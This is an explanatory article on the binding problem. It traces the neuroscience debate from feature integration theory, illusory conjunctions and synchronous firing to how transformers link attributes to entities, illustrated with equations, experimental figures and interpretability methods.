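# The neuroscience binding debate and how transformers keep attributes attached to objects

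## What the binding problem is, in brains and in transformers

Binding means representing which features belong to the same object or entity. The binding problem is the question of how a system does this when it registers the features of several objects separately. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued since about 1980 over how brains do it. Since 2023, researchers have asked the same question about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many image models.

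A picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square beside a red circle. People can easily tell the two pictures apart, so their brains must hold more than a list of the colours and shapes.

Vectors make the difficulty exact. A vector here is a list of numbers that stands for the activity of many neurons, or of many units in an artificial network. Suppose that each feature has its own vector, and that the system represents a scene by adding up the vectors of whatever is in it:

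$$x_1 = f_{red} + f_{square} + f_{blue} + f_{circle}$$

$$x_2 = f_{blue} + f_{square} + f_{red} + f_{circle}$$

The order of addition makes no difference, so $x_1 = x_2$. A decoder that receives only this sum gets the same input from both pictures, so it cannot tell them apart. Making it larger or training it longer doesn't help, because the sum has already lost the information. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same argument with animals in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. The sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector describes a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck equally well.

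The problem comes from plain addition, not from vectors as such. One fix in their survey is to multiply the first item by a matrix $A$ and the second by a different matrix $B$ before adding. The first picture then becomes $A(f_{red} + f_{square}) + B(f_{blue} + f_{circle})$. Swapping the colours changes this total by $(A - B)(f_{blue} - f_{red})$, which is generally not zero. The drawback is that red now has two vectors, $Af_{red}$ when it belongs to the first object and $Bf_{red}$ when it belongs to the second.

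Position can also be attached to the wrong object, so adding it as one more separate feature does not solve the binding problem. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1995) retells a 1961 example from Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, an early neural network. A toy visual system has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the view and one to any object in the lower half. An output cell that should detect a square in the upper half can only check whether the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active, so it also responds to a triangle in the upper half with a square in the lower half. Von der Malsburg calls this fusing of several objects' features the "superposition catastrophe".

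In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature code, which records whether each feature is present, from an object code, which records whether each possible object is present. The feature code can be worked out from the object code, but not the other way round. Their test images each contain 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. Specifying the features in such an image takes 7.0 bits on average (a bit is one choice between two equally likely options), and specifying the objects takes 39.9. A perfect list of features therefore lacks about 33 bits of the information needed to specify the objects.

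### Several problems under one name

In a 2013 review, computer scientist Jerome Feldman tried to reduce the confusion around the term "binding problem". According to *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (van der Velde and de Kamps, 2015), the review separates four problems: coordination, the subjective unity of perception, visual feature binding and variable binding.

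Coordination is the most general binding problem. Any system whose parts hold different information has to combine it somehow in order to act. *The Binding Problem(s)* (Feldman, 2010), an earlier draft, compares this to the problem facing a company, or the intelligence agencies that had several warnings about a man who flew to Detroit with explosives at Christmas 2009 but failed to connect them. The subjective unity of perception is the problem of why a person seems to see one whole, detailed scene when the brain contains no such picture. Feldman thought science had no explanation for this. This section sets the question aside because a system can keep red with the square whether or not it experiences anything.

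The square and the circle are an example of feature binding. Feldman considered it fairly well understood, but Huang and colleagues, 16 years after the draft, still describe the brain's method as largely an open problem. Variable binding concerns roles and what fills them. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, and a reader has to work out who loves whom. Nobody could store the answers in advance, because there are too many possible sentences. Van der Velde and de Kamps cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English-sized vocabularies allow some $10^{20}$ sentences of 20 words or fewer, and people understand new ones all the time.

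Language models face a version of variable binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use passages such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. Swapping the two countries changes the answer, even though the passage still contains the same words. The pairing of person and country first appears in the passage, so it must be in the activations, the numbers the network computes for each input, rather than in the weights, the numbers fixed by training. Vision models face a version of feature binding, with colours and shapes in place of people and countries.

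### Four kinds of solution

The most direct solution is a conjunction code, which has a separate unit or direction for each combination of features. The "red square" unit is active for the first picture and inactive for the second, so the code is unambiguous. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) notes that the visual cortex contains such cells, for example neurons that respond only to red vertical lines.

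The number of units a conjunction code needs grows quickly. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 units if each feature has its own, and 64 if each combination does. Add eight sizes and the numbers are 24 and 512; add eight positions and they are 32 and 4,096. Each further property adds to the first count and multiplies the second. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion, and Roelfsema, like von der Malsburg, concludes that the possible combinations outnumber the brain's neurons. However, Velik (2012), in *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, reports calculations by the neuroscientists Geoffrey Ghose and John Maunsell, who estimated how many neurons the visual cortex would need for every view a person could distinguish and found the explosion no real obstacle. Even if they are right about the numbers, a combination that has never occurred before has no unit to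 represent it, and von der Malsburg stresses how much training a network needs to build one.

A binding tag avoids that problem. It is a signal carried alongside a feature that marks which object the feature belongs to but gives no information about the feature itself. Red and square share one tag, blue and circle share another, and the same two tags can be reused for any other pair of objects. Synchronous firing is the best-known candidate for such a tag in the brain. Each tag has to stay attached to its own feature, because simply adding two tag vectors to the sums above would still give both pictures the same total. Something must also respond to the tags. Feldman held that only labels such as synchrony could bind new combinations. Van der Velde and de Kamps reply that in the models Feldman favoured, synchrony affects behaviour only through connections already in place to detect it.

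Location can serve as a tag that links an object's features. If one map stores colours by position and another stores shapes by position, the colour and shape at the same position belong together. Memory experiments give this some support. In *Neural architecture for feature binding in visual working memory*, people's errors fitted a model that links colour to orientation only through shared location. The method depends on the maps staying precise, and it can't separate the features of two objects in the same place.

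The last kind of solution is to select one object at a time. While only the red square is active, its colour and shape can only be paired with each other. The system can also select an object without fully silencing the other. If it doubles the weights on red and square, the sum becomes $2f_{red} + 2f_{square} + f_{blue} + f_{circle}$, which no longer matches the swapped picture. But the extra weight could mean either that an object is selected or that a feature is stronger, and going through the objects in turn takes time. The four kinds of solution are also easy to combine. For example, a system can use location to choose which object to select.

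### Neurons and visual areas

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it fires per second. Its receptive field is the part of the visual field where a stimulus changes its firing. Visual signals enter the cortex mainly through area V1, where receptive fields are small and many neurons respond to the orientation of a line. Neurons in V4, further along the route that serves object recognition, respond to colour and fragments of shape. Neurons in MT, on another route, respond to the direction of motion.

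Receptive fields grow along the visual pathway. Near the centre of gaze, a V4 field is typically several degrees wide, many times the width of the full moon, and fields further on can cover the whole central part of the view. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, trace the binding problem to this growth. If every neuron had a tiny field, the brain could join the colour and shape signals from neurons with the same field. But a large field can contain both the square and the circle, and the number of possible wrong pairings rises exponentially with the number of objects inside it. Large fields are still useful because they probably help the brain recognise an object wherever it appears.

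Some researchers doubt that there is a problem to solve. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that it may be an artefact of the old view that one area handles colour and another motion. Recordings and brain scans now show most visual areas responding to several features at once. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, a reply to claims of this sort, points to cases in which people see the wrong colours and movements joined. Brain scans by JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu, part of the symposium *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* organised by Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik (2026), also count against dismissing the problem. Taylor and Xu could read both colour and form from nearly every region they examined along the object-recognition route, but the regions generally carried the two independently and did not code particular combinations.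 That is enough for the ambiguity to arise, because the argument from sums requires only that the contributions of colour and shape add up independently, not that the two occupy different areas.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are word pieces in a language model and small square patches in an image model. Each token has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream, written $x_i$ for token $i$.

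Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Each head uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from every token's vector:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It then compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of the tokens available to it, and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

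Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The better a key matches the query, the larger its weight, and the weights add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, passed through one more matrix:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The layer adds $o_i$ to $x_i$. In most language models, token $i$ can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, while in a standard vision transformer, every patch can receive information from every other patch.

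Suppose a language model reads "The square is red and the circle is blue. The colour of the square is". To continue correctly, the model needs an attention head to copy information from "red" rather than "blue". If the keys recorded only that a token was a colour word, both words would get the same weight and the head would return an even blend of red and blue. The activations must therefore link "red" to the square in a form that a query can match.

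Separate tokens let a transformer avoid the ambiguity of sums, since "red" and "blue" each keep their own vector. The problem returns when one token gathers information about several objects, as the last token of a prompt or the summary token of an image model often does. Even then, the network can do more than add vectors, because the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ transform what a head copies, much as $A$ and $B$ did above. Wattenberg and Viégas draw this parallel but call it inexact, partly because each head's matrix passes on only some of the dimensions and different heads' matrices are not guaranteed to keep their contents separate.

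### Reading and changing activations

A feature direction is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property, such as red. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store information in activations that are sums of feature directions, each multiplied by a weight $a_i$ for how strongly its feature is present. If the directions are nearly at right angles and few features are present at once, the dot product of the activation with direction $f_i$ is roughly $a_i$. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the directions.

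Researchers often test whether activations contain a piece of information by training a probe, a small model that predicts the information from the activations. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations, while others allow products between activations or use a small neural network. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it, a limit that Huang and colleagues acknowledge for their own probes.

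Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in particular activations. Feng and Steinhardt, who call it causal mediation analysis, first run the model on one passage, say one about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and save its activations. Then they run it on a second passage with other people and countries, such as Carol in Italy and Dave in Peru. They replace the activations at "France" with those from "Italy" at every layer and hold the rest of the first passage's activations fixed. Finally, they ask the model which city each person is in. If it now answers Rome for Alice and still answers Bangkok for Bob, the activations at that one token determine which country it uses for Alice. If it still answers Paris for Alice, the information it uses must come from somewhere else.

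## 1980 to 1992: attention joins the features found at a location

Feature integration theory is the best-known psychological account of binding. In this theory, which combines two of the solutions above, location links an object's features and the visual system deals with one object at a time. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people first register features automatically and across the whole visual field at once, and identify objects only afterwards, by attending to one place after another.

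The psychologist Anne Treisman had been working towards this idea for years. *How feature integration theory integrated cognitive psychology, neurophysiology, and psychophysics* (Kristjánsson and Egeth, 2019) quotes a 1969 paper in which she asked how someone who sees a large red H and a small black G knows which size and colour belong to which letter. One suggestion she considered was that the brain labels each signal with its place or time of origin, and the 1980 theory gave the main role to place.

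### From feature maps to objects

In the theory's developed form, separate maps for colour and shape respond to the whole scene in parallel, so the red square on the left and the blue circle on the right make red, blue, square and circle all active. A master map of locations marks that there is something on the left and something on the right, but not what. Attention acts as a window on the master map. When the window is on the left, attention selects the features linked to that place, red and square, and joins them into a temporary representation of one object. The brain can then compare this representation with familiar objects. Attention then moves to the right and joins blue and circle in the same way.

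Outside the window of attention, features are "free floating". Treisman and Gelade's explanation for why people don't experience colours without shapes is that the visual system still joins unattended features before they reach awareness. It relies on expectation where it can and otherwise joins them at random. Experience therefore stops people from seeing a blue sun in a yellow sky, but it doesn't stop them from mistakenly seeing a blue square.

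### Searching for one feature or for two

If attention has to join features one location at a time, adding objects to a display should slow the search for a combination of features but not the search for a single feature. Treisman and Gelade tested this with cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters, mostly brown Ts and green Xs. In the conjunction condition, six people looked for a green T, which shares its colour with half of the other letters and its shape with the rest. In the feature condition, they looked for either a blue letter or an S. They pressed one key if they found a target and another if they did not.

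The theory makes a quantitative prediction. If checking one item takes time $b$, and everything else takes time $a$, a person who checks $N$ items in turn and stops at the target should take on average

$$T_{absent} = a + bN, \qquad T_{present} = a + b\,\frac{N+1}{2}$$

because the target turns up, on average, about halfway through. Search time should therefore rise half as steeply with a target as without one.

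| Target | Extra time per item, target present | Extra time per item, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Green T (conjunction) | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |
| Blue letter or S (single feature) | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |

The conjunction slopes have a ratio of 0.43, close to the predicted half, and a straight line fits the times almost perfectly. With 30 letters, the fitted lines give search times of about 1.26 seconds for a green T and 0.54 seconds for a blue letter or an S. With only one letter on the card, the conjunction search was no slower than the feature search, as the theory predicts, because there was no other letter whose features could be confused with its own.

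Conjunction search might also be slow simply because it is harder, or because the target resembles every other item in some way. Treisman and Gelade varied the difficulty by making the colours and shapes easier or harder to tell apart. With a target present, the search time per item went from 20.5 to 55.1 milliseconds, but the straight lines and the ratio of roughly one half remained. They tested resemblance by asking people to find a medium ellipse among smaller and larger ones. This search was often slower than the search for a green T, but the times levelled off as ellipses were added instead of rising in a straight line.

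Treisman and Gelade also tested whether practice would create a conjunction code, in effect a "green T" detector. Two people practiced for 1,664 trials, but their search times still rose linearly with the number of letters. Treisman and Gelade acknowledged that longer or different training might have worked.

### Guided search and the noise account

People find some conjunctions faster than the theory predicted. Howard Egeth, Robert Virzi and Hadley Garbart reported in 1984 that people can restrict a search to items of one colour. Someone looking for a green T can ignore the brown letters, which halves the number of letters to check. Later experiments found that when the features are easy to tell apart, search for some conjunctions hardly slows as items are added. Treisman revised the theory to let the feature maps suppress the locations of unwanted features. By 1988 she was calling it "certainly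 too simple" in a lecture that Kristjánsson and Egeth quote.

Jeremy Wolfe, Kyle Cave and Susan Franzel built a different revision, guided search, in 1989. In their model, the feature maps tell attention where to go first. For a green T, the colour map adds activation at every green item and the shape map adds activation at every T:

$$p_j = c_j + s_j + \text{noise}$$

Here $p_j$ is the priority of location $j$, $c_j$ is the contribution from colour and $s_j$ is the contribution from shape. Only the green T gets both, so it tends to have the highest priority. Attention goes almost straight to it when the noise is small, but when the noise is large, attention visits several wrong items first and search time grows with their number. Guided search explains fast conjunction searches while keeping the claim that attention binds features, because the sum can pick out a promising location before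 the object there is identified.

The latest version keeps that division of labour. In *Guided Search 6.0*, Wolfe (2021) adds recent experience, reward and the meaning of the scene to the two kinds of feature guidance, which are driven by the viewer's goal and by whatever stands out. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, describes the model as the state-of-the-art descendant of feature integration theory. In a talk called *How do we find what we are looking for*, Wolfe put the time needed to bind and recognise an attended item at more than 150 milliseconds, but typical conjunction searches take only 10 to 50 milliseconds per item. Attention must therefore select new items before it has finished with earlier ones. This change from earlier versions matters for binding because it means the slope of a search graph can't be the time it takes to bind one object.

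Some researchers doubt that the slopes show a serial process. Suppose that the target and the other items differ by $d$ on each relevant dimension, and that every reading of a colour or shape carries independent noise of size $\sigma$. A person searching for one feature can use one reading per item, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $d/\sigma$. A person searching for a conjunction has to add two readings, although each wrong item differs from the target on only one of them, so the ratio falls to $d/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)$. Every extra item is another chance for noise to make a wrong item look right, and this hurts the conjunction search more, even if the brain processes all the items at once. *The Lower Visual Search Efficiency for Conjunctions Is Due to Noise* supports this account with experiments on search accuracy in brief displays, which controlled for similarity, distance from the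 centre of gaze and eye movements. The noise account does not need a moving window, but it still requires adding the colour and shape readings from the same item, so it assumes binding by location.

### Illusory conjunctions

In 1982, Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested the theory more directly than search times could. In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (reprinted 2012), they prevented people from attending to each object to see whether they would join the wrong features. The paper's opening example is a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase, which people hardly ever see as a green rose in a red vase. The theory predicts such errors, called illusory conjunctions, when a display is too brief or another task takes up attention.

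*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of the experiments. People briefly saw a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. They had to report the digits first and then say whether a particular letter, such as a red N, had been present. Reporting the digits first was meant to spread their attention across the row. Some displays contained a green N and a red X, so swapping their colours would produce the target. Others contained a green N but nothing red.

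A person can also answer wrongly by misreading green as red, or by guessing. The second kind of display, in which nothing is red, measures how often that happens. The experiment used five colours, so two of the four wrong colours someone could give the N were elsewhere in the display and two were not. Misreading and guessing should therefore be about as common in both kinds of display. People wrongly reported the target on 22% of trials when nothing was red and on 35% when another letter was red. The difference of 13 percentage points is the estimate of how often illusory conjunctions occurred. People detected real targets only 68% of the time, so they were seeing the letters poorly.

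One objection is that people might report a red N because they noticed red and an N separately, not because they saw a red N. Prinzmetal tested this with lines inside two rows of circles. People had to report whether they saw a plus sign, and some displays contained only a separate vertical and horizontal line. They reported a plus on 22% of trials when the two lines were in the same row and on 15% when they were in different rows, although the distance between the lines was the same. With two parallel lines, which cannot make a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%. Noticing the lines separately can't explain the difference between rows. Five of the 12 people also remarked, unprompted, that they had seen more pluses or lines than the displays could contain. The result also shows that location isn't the only factor, since the visual system is more likely to join features from the same perceptual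 group.

It is harder to show that inattention causes the errors. In another of the 1982 experiments, people saw four coloured shapes between two digits, and a marker then showed which shape to describe. They gave it features of the other shapes more often than features that were absent from the display. This effect disappeared in a version without the digit task. But Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the two versions also differed in exposure time, how soon people could answer and whether they knew where to look. When they removed those differences, wrong combinations outnumbered absent features just as clearly without the digit task as with it. They concluded that the difference in frequency between the two kinds of error is irrelevant to feature integration.

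Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that researchers have mixed up two phenomena. Crowding, the interference between neighbouring shapes away from the centre of gaze, can explain most reported illusory conjunctions, because they involve objects close together. It occurs even with ample time and attention. In one experiment, people still miscombined closely spaced letters when the display stayed on for 15 seconds. Errors between distant objects are rarer and need brief displays and a second task, so they are the better evidence that attention joins features.

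Henderson and McClelland reproduced these distant errors by showing two digits and two coloured letters. They corrected for guessing. With four possible colours, a guess names the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time. Errors above that rate were common when the target letter lay just inside a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. The other letter's position made little difference, which is hard to explain if two letters get mixed up only when both are inside a window of attention. The errors vanished when people knew in advance that they would report the letter before the digits. They shrank but persisted when people learned the order only after the display, so fading memory is not the whole cause. Henderson and McClelland propose that attending to a digit weakens processing of the area beside it, and that colour from elsewhere fills the gap.

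### Do features carry their locations?

If features float free of locations, people should sometimes be able to identify a feature without knowing where it is. In two of the 1980 experiments, people searched for an orange letter or an H among pink Os and blue Xs. When they got the target's location wrong, they still identified it correctly 68% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A rival view is that features have imprecise locations, so people can see a colour on a neighbouring shape. This predicts more errors between items that are closer together. Treisman and Schmidt found no effect of distance, but most later studies did.

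Hann (1994), in *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, reasoned that if a loose vertical line and a loose horizontal line merge into a plus, a person should see one item fewer. But people who reported an illusory plus did not count fewer items, and they were less confident about it than about a real one. This is evidence against features simply moving from one object to another, though the visual system might use the same line twice.

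R.M., a man with Balint's syndrome, made the most striking errors. People with this syndrome have damage to both parietal lobes and great difficulty seeing more than one object at a time. Two strokes had damaged R.M.'s parietal and occipital lobes but spared his temporal and frontal lobes. Reynolds and Desimone report that he often gave one letter the colour of another even after looking at the pair for up to 10 seconds. He did better at spotting a target that stood out by a single feature.

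The long viewing time makes hurried guessing an unlikely explanation for R.M.'s errors. *A world unglued* reports that he was also very poor at saying where an object was, either on the screen or relative to another object. Treisman's theory predicts both problems if the damage disrupts the master map, and the rival view predicts them if the damage makes every feature's location less precise. *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features* notes that healthy people mostly join features that are close together, whereas people with parietal damage also join distant ones. Both views therefore give location a central role, and R.M.'s case does not show which is correct.

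### Object files and overlapping objects

When a bird takes off from a branch, its location, outline and perhaps its apparent colour change, but people still see one bird. Joining features by location at a single moment can't explain this. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system keeps an object file, a temporary record of one object's attributes. The system identifies the file by the object's location at a given time, not by its name or appearance. As the object moves or changes, the system updates the file instead of opening a new one. Treisman described object files the same way in an award lecture covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*.

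Their preview experiment tested whether a letter stays attached to a moving object. Two frames appeared on a screen, each containing a different letter. The letters vanished and the empty frames moved to new positions. A single letter then appeared in one frame, and the person named it as fast as possible. This letter was the one that had been in that frame, the one from the other frame or a new one.

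People named a letter fastest when it reappeared in its original frame. They were slower when it reappeared in the other frame, but still faster than with a new letter, as expected if seeing a letter makes it easier to recognise again. The object-specific benefit is how much faster they named the letter in the same frame than in the other frame. Familiarity cannot explain this benefit, because both letters had appeared in the preview. People must have kept track of which letter went with which frame while the frames moved.

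Feature integration theory never settled which coordinate system defines a location. The eyes jump several times a second, so the image of a stationary object keeps landing on different parts of the retina. The Psychonomic Society's *AP&P Digital Event* includes the objection that the theory, like others built on maps, leaves the question "What space?" unanswered.

Overlapping objects are a further difficulty for the idea that attention selects locations. In 1984 John Duncan briefly showed people a box with a line drawn through it. They could report two properties of the box, such as its size and the side with a gap, about as well as one. They did worse when one property belonged to the box and the other to the line, although both objects occupied the same small area. If attention selected a round area, it would have taken in both objects, and the two tasks should have been equally easy.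 Attention could still select locations if it spread over only the points belonging to one object, since the line and the box cover different points. The visual system would then have to work out which points belong together before attention could select them. Some neuroscientists have proposed that it does so by raising the firing rates of the neurons that respond to the same object.

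## 1981 to 1999: synchronous firing as a tag, and the case against it

According to the temporal synchrony hypothesis, the brain marks which neurons belong together by the timing of their spikes instead of the number. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), von der Malsburg argued that conventional brain theory had no way to express relations between active cells, such as two of them representing parts of the same object.

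Under this proposal each neuron carries two signals at once, as Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, explain in a long critique of it. Its firing rate indicates how well the stimulus in its receptive field suits it. The timing of its spikes marks which group of neurons it currently belongs to. Suppose that four neurons respond to red, blue, square and circle, and that each fires three spikes in 75 milliseconds:

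| Neuron | Spike times (ms), red square and blue circle | Spike times (ms), blue square and red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 25, 50 | 0, 25, 50 |
| Square | 0, 25, 50 | 12, 37, 62 |
| Blue | 12, 37, 62 | 12, 37, 62 |
| Circle | 12, 37, 62 | 0, 25, 50 |

A decoder that only counts spikes gets three from every neuron in both pictures, so it faces the same ambiguity as before. A decoder that compares spike times can tell the pictures apart. Let $s_i(t)$ be 1 if neuron $i$ fires in millisecond $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let angle brackets stand for an average over time. The firing rate and the excess of coincidences are then

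$$r_i = \langle s_i(t) \rangle, \qquad c_{ij} = \langle s_i(t)\, s_j(t) \rangle - r_i r_j$$

For red and square, $c_{ij}$ is positive in the first picture and slightly negative in the second, while all four firing rates stay the same. The neurons in a group need to fire together, but they don't need to fire at regular intervals.

Von der Malsburg also proposed that synapses, the connections between neurons, switch rapidly between conducting and non-conducting states, controlled by correlations in the neurons' firing. Neurons that fire together could then form a temporary circuit and regroup a moment later. The brain would not need a separate conjunction cell for every combination of features, and it could represent new combinations immediately.

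Firing rates are less suited than synchrony to tagging related responses. *Oscillations, Synchrony, and Neuronal Codes* points out that strong responses are not necessarily related, since a bright stimulus also makes neurons fire strongly.

In the 1981 version, the visual input could create the synchrony, for example among neurons responding to the parts of a figure that stands out from its background. The neuroscientist Wolf Singer and his colleagues later developed a version for the visual cortex in which the brain's own oscillations generate the timing.

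### Synchronous firing in the visual cortex of cats

In 1989, Charles Gray, Singer and their colleagues published the experiments that made the hypothesis famous. They recorded from V1 in anaesthetised cats while bars of light moved across the animals' view. At many sites the neurons fired in clusters that recurred 40 to 60 times a second, a rhythm neuroscientists call a gamma oscillation. The clusters were synchronised with the local field potential, a signal that sums the electrical activity of many neurons near the electrode.

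The group then compared pairs of sites and found that those 2 to 7 millimetres apart could fire in synchrony with almost no lag, according to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, a history of research on gamma rhythms. The sites' receptive fields could be entirely separate, but their neurons often preferred almost the same line orientation.

The usual measure of synchrony between two sites is the cross-correlogram:

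$$C(\tau) = \sum_t s_1(t)\, s_2(t + \tau)$$

A cross-correlogram counts how often a spike at one recording site comes $\tau$ milliseconds after a spike at another. A peak near $\tau = 0$ suggests that the two sites fire together.

The most striking result came from sites about 7 millimetres apart. Their correlation was strongest when one long bar swept across both receptive fields, weaker when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and weakest when they moved in opposite directions. The long bar and the two bars moving in the same direction put nearly the same light inside each receptive field, so the weaker correlation for the pair must have come from what lay between the fields. The hypothesis predicts this order if the cat's brain treats the long bar as one object and the bars moving in opposite directions as two.

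In later experiments the group found similar synchrony between V1 and the neighbouring area V2, and between the two hemispheres. The hypothesis requires synchrony between hemispheres because each receives only half of the view, and many objects extend across the middle.

### Flicker and human perception

If synchrony binds features, people should find it harder to group parts of one region that flicker at different times. Brief visual events make cortical neurons fire in bursts that can last as little as 10 milliseconds, with start times that vary by only a few milliseconds across repetitions. This timing is at least as precise as the synchrony in the cat recordings, so different flicker times should put the neurons' responses out of sync.

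Daniel Kiper and colleagues tested this in 1996. They showed people short lines whose orientation differed between regions, and varied the relative timing of the lines. The timing had no detectable effect on how well people separated the regions. Manfred Fahle and Christof Koch had reached a similar conclusion the year before.

In other experiments, though, people could use timing to see a figure when nothing else distinguished it from its background. Shadlen and Movshon conclude that shared timing, like shared colour, is one of several cues that the visual system can use or ignore. That fits the 1981 suggestion that visual input creates synchrony, but is harder to reconcile with the later version. A defender of that version could reply that the brain's internal rhythm is separate from the timing that flicker imposes. The neurons that read the tag would then need some way to distinguish the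 two, and nobody had proposed one.

### How the brain decides what to group

*A solution to the binding problem?*, a short 1996 article, argued that new results and theoretical insights cast doubt on the role of synchrony. Shadlen and Movshon developed such doubts into a systematic case against the hypothesis. They first pointed out that it concerns how the brain signals a grouping, not how it works out which features to group. Computer scientists who had tried to divide images into objects knew how difficult that second task was.

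Their main example is a heap of four overlapping arrows, which people easily tell apart. Two pieces of outline can line up and have the same colour even though they belong to different arrows. A neuron in V1 responds to only a small part of the picture, so a rule that links aligned edges of the same colour would link the wrong pieces. To group the edges correctly, the brain has to work out which arrow is in front and which surface each edge belongs to, and it may need to know what arrows look like.

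Motion poses a similar problem. When a cross moves diagonally up and to the right, a V1 neuron whose small receptive field covers one edge of the cross registers only upward or only rightward movement. Some neurons in MT, which have larger receptive fields, combine these signals and respond to the true direction. V1, where Singer's group had found the synchrony, therefore often lacks the information needed for grouping.

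Higher areas might determine the grouping and impose synchrony on V1 through feedback. Shadlen and Movshon doubted that this would be useful, since the higher areas would already have determined the grouping. They acknowledged that it might help because a neuron that recognises an object may be too general to identify every edge belonging to it. But the feedback would have to target neurons with particular preferred orientations in particular layers of the cortex, and change those targets from moment to moment. The known feedback connections looked far too coarse for that.

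Brain damage also suggested that binding happens after early visual processing. Damage to early visual areas causes many problems with sight, but none that clearly involve binding, unlike the parietal damage in Balint's syndrome. Shadlen and Movshon therefore proposed that the parietal cortex completes the binding computation to guide action. Some neurons there respond to a target when a monkey intends to look at it, and their activity also depends on a signal elsewhere in the view that indicates where to look. In this sense, they bind the signal to the target using ordinary firing rates. The range of possible actions would also limit the number of groupings the brain has to consider. Shadlen and Movshon called this only the skeleton of an alternative and did not specify how the computation works.

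### Parts across space and features in one place

The arrows and the red square are different kinds of binding problem, because the arrows require the brain to join parts in different places, while the square requires it to join a colour to a shape or orientation at a single place. Shadlen and Movshon thought that joining features at one place probably has a fairly simple solution, because the maps in the visual cortex already give every feature a location. That location serves as the tag, as it does in Treisman's theory.

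They treated the two cases differently because one requires far more units than the other. Suppose a visual area has 100 locations and must distinguish eight colours and eight orientations at each one. Separate units for each colour and each orientation would total 1,600, and units for every pair of colour and orientation would total only 6,400. But 20 pieces of outline scattered across a picture can form more than a million different groups, so giving each group its own unit soon becomes impossible.

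This distinction limits what the cat experiments can show about the red square. They concerned pieces of a bar in different places and did not test whether a neuron that signals colour synchronises with one that signals shape. Shadlen and Movshon still considered the colour problem unsolved. They noted that nobody knew how the brain recognises combinations, and that location may not be enough where differently coloured patterns are close together.

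### Reading the tag

Supporters of synchrony proposed that some neurons read the tag by acting as coincidence detectors, which fire when several inputs arrive at nearly the same time. Shadlen and Movshon objected that a cell that detects when particular neurons fire together is hard to distinguish from the conjunction cell that synchrony was supposed to replace. For example, a cell that fires when the "red" and "square" neurons fire together is a "red square" cell.

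Synchrony would still help a cell that detects, for example, red squares. If the cell responded only to coincident inputs, it need not respond to a blue square beside a red circle, as a cell that adds up firing rates would. But the brain would still need a detector for every combination it had to recognise. Synchrony could instead raise the firing of a whole population of later neurons, without a separate detector for each combination. Those neurons would then have no tags of their own, and the binding problem would recur at the next stage of processing.

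Coincidence detectors also have to cope with chance. Shadlen and Movshon calculated how often this would matter for a neuron with ten inputs, each firing independently at 10 spikes per second. Together the inputs deliver 100 spikes per second, or an average of 0.5 in any 5 milliseconds. Starting from any one spike, the probability that at least three more arrive within 5 milliseconds is

$$P(\text{at least } 3) = 1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.014$$

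A neuron that fires whenever four spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds would therefore fire by chance about once a second. The threshold makes a large difference:

| Spikes needed within 5 ms | Probability, starting from a given spike | Approximate chance firings per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of four, chance firing is rare enough for a response to be informative. The response doesn't identify which four of the ten inputs were active, since there are 210 possible groups, but other neurons with partly overlapping inputs could narrow this down. With a threshold of five or more, chance firing is hardly a problem, but the neuron then needs at least half of its inputs to be active, so its wiring already makes it function much like a conjunction cell.

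Real cortical neurons have far more inputs, typically 3,000 to 10,000 synapses each, about 85% of them excitatory. Roughly 1,000 nearby neurons excite a typical cell directly. If just those neighbours fired at 10 spikes per second, about 50 spikes would arrive every 5 milliseconds. Shadlen and Movshon estimated that a cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each spike it sends. Almost every spike therefore arrives with many others, whether or not the neurons that sent them represent the same object.

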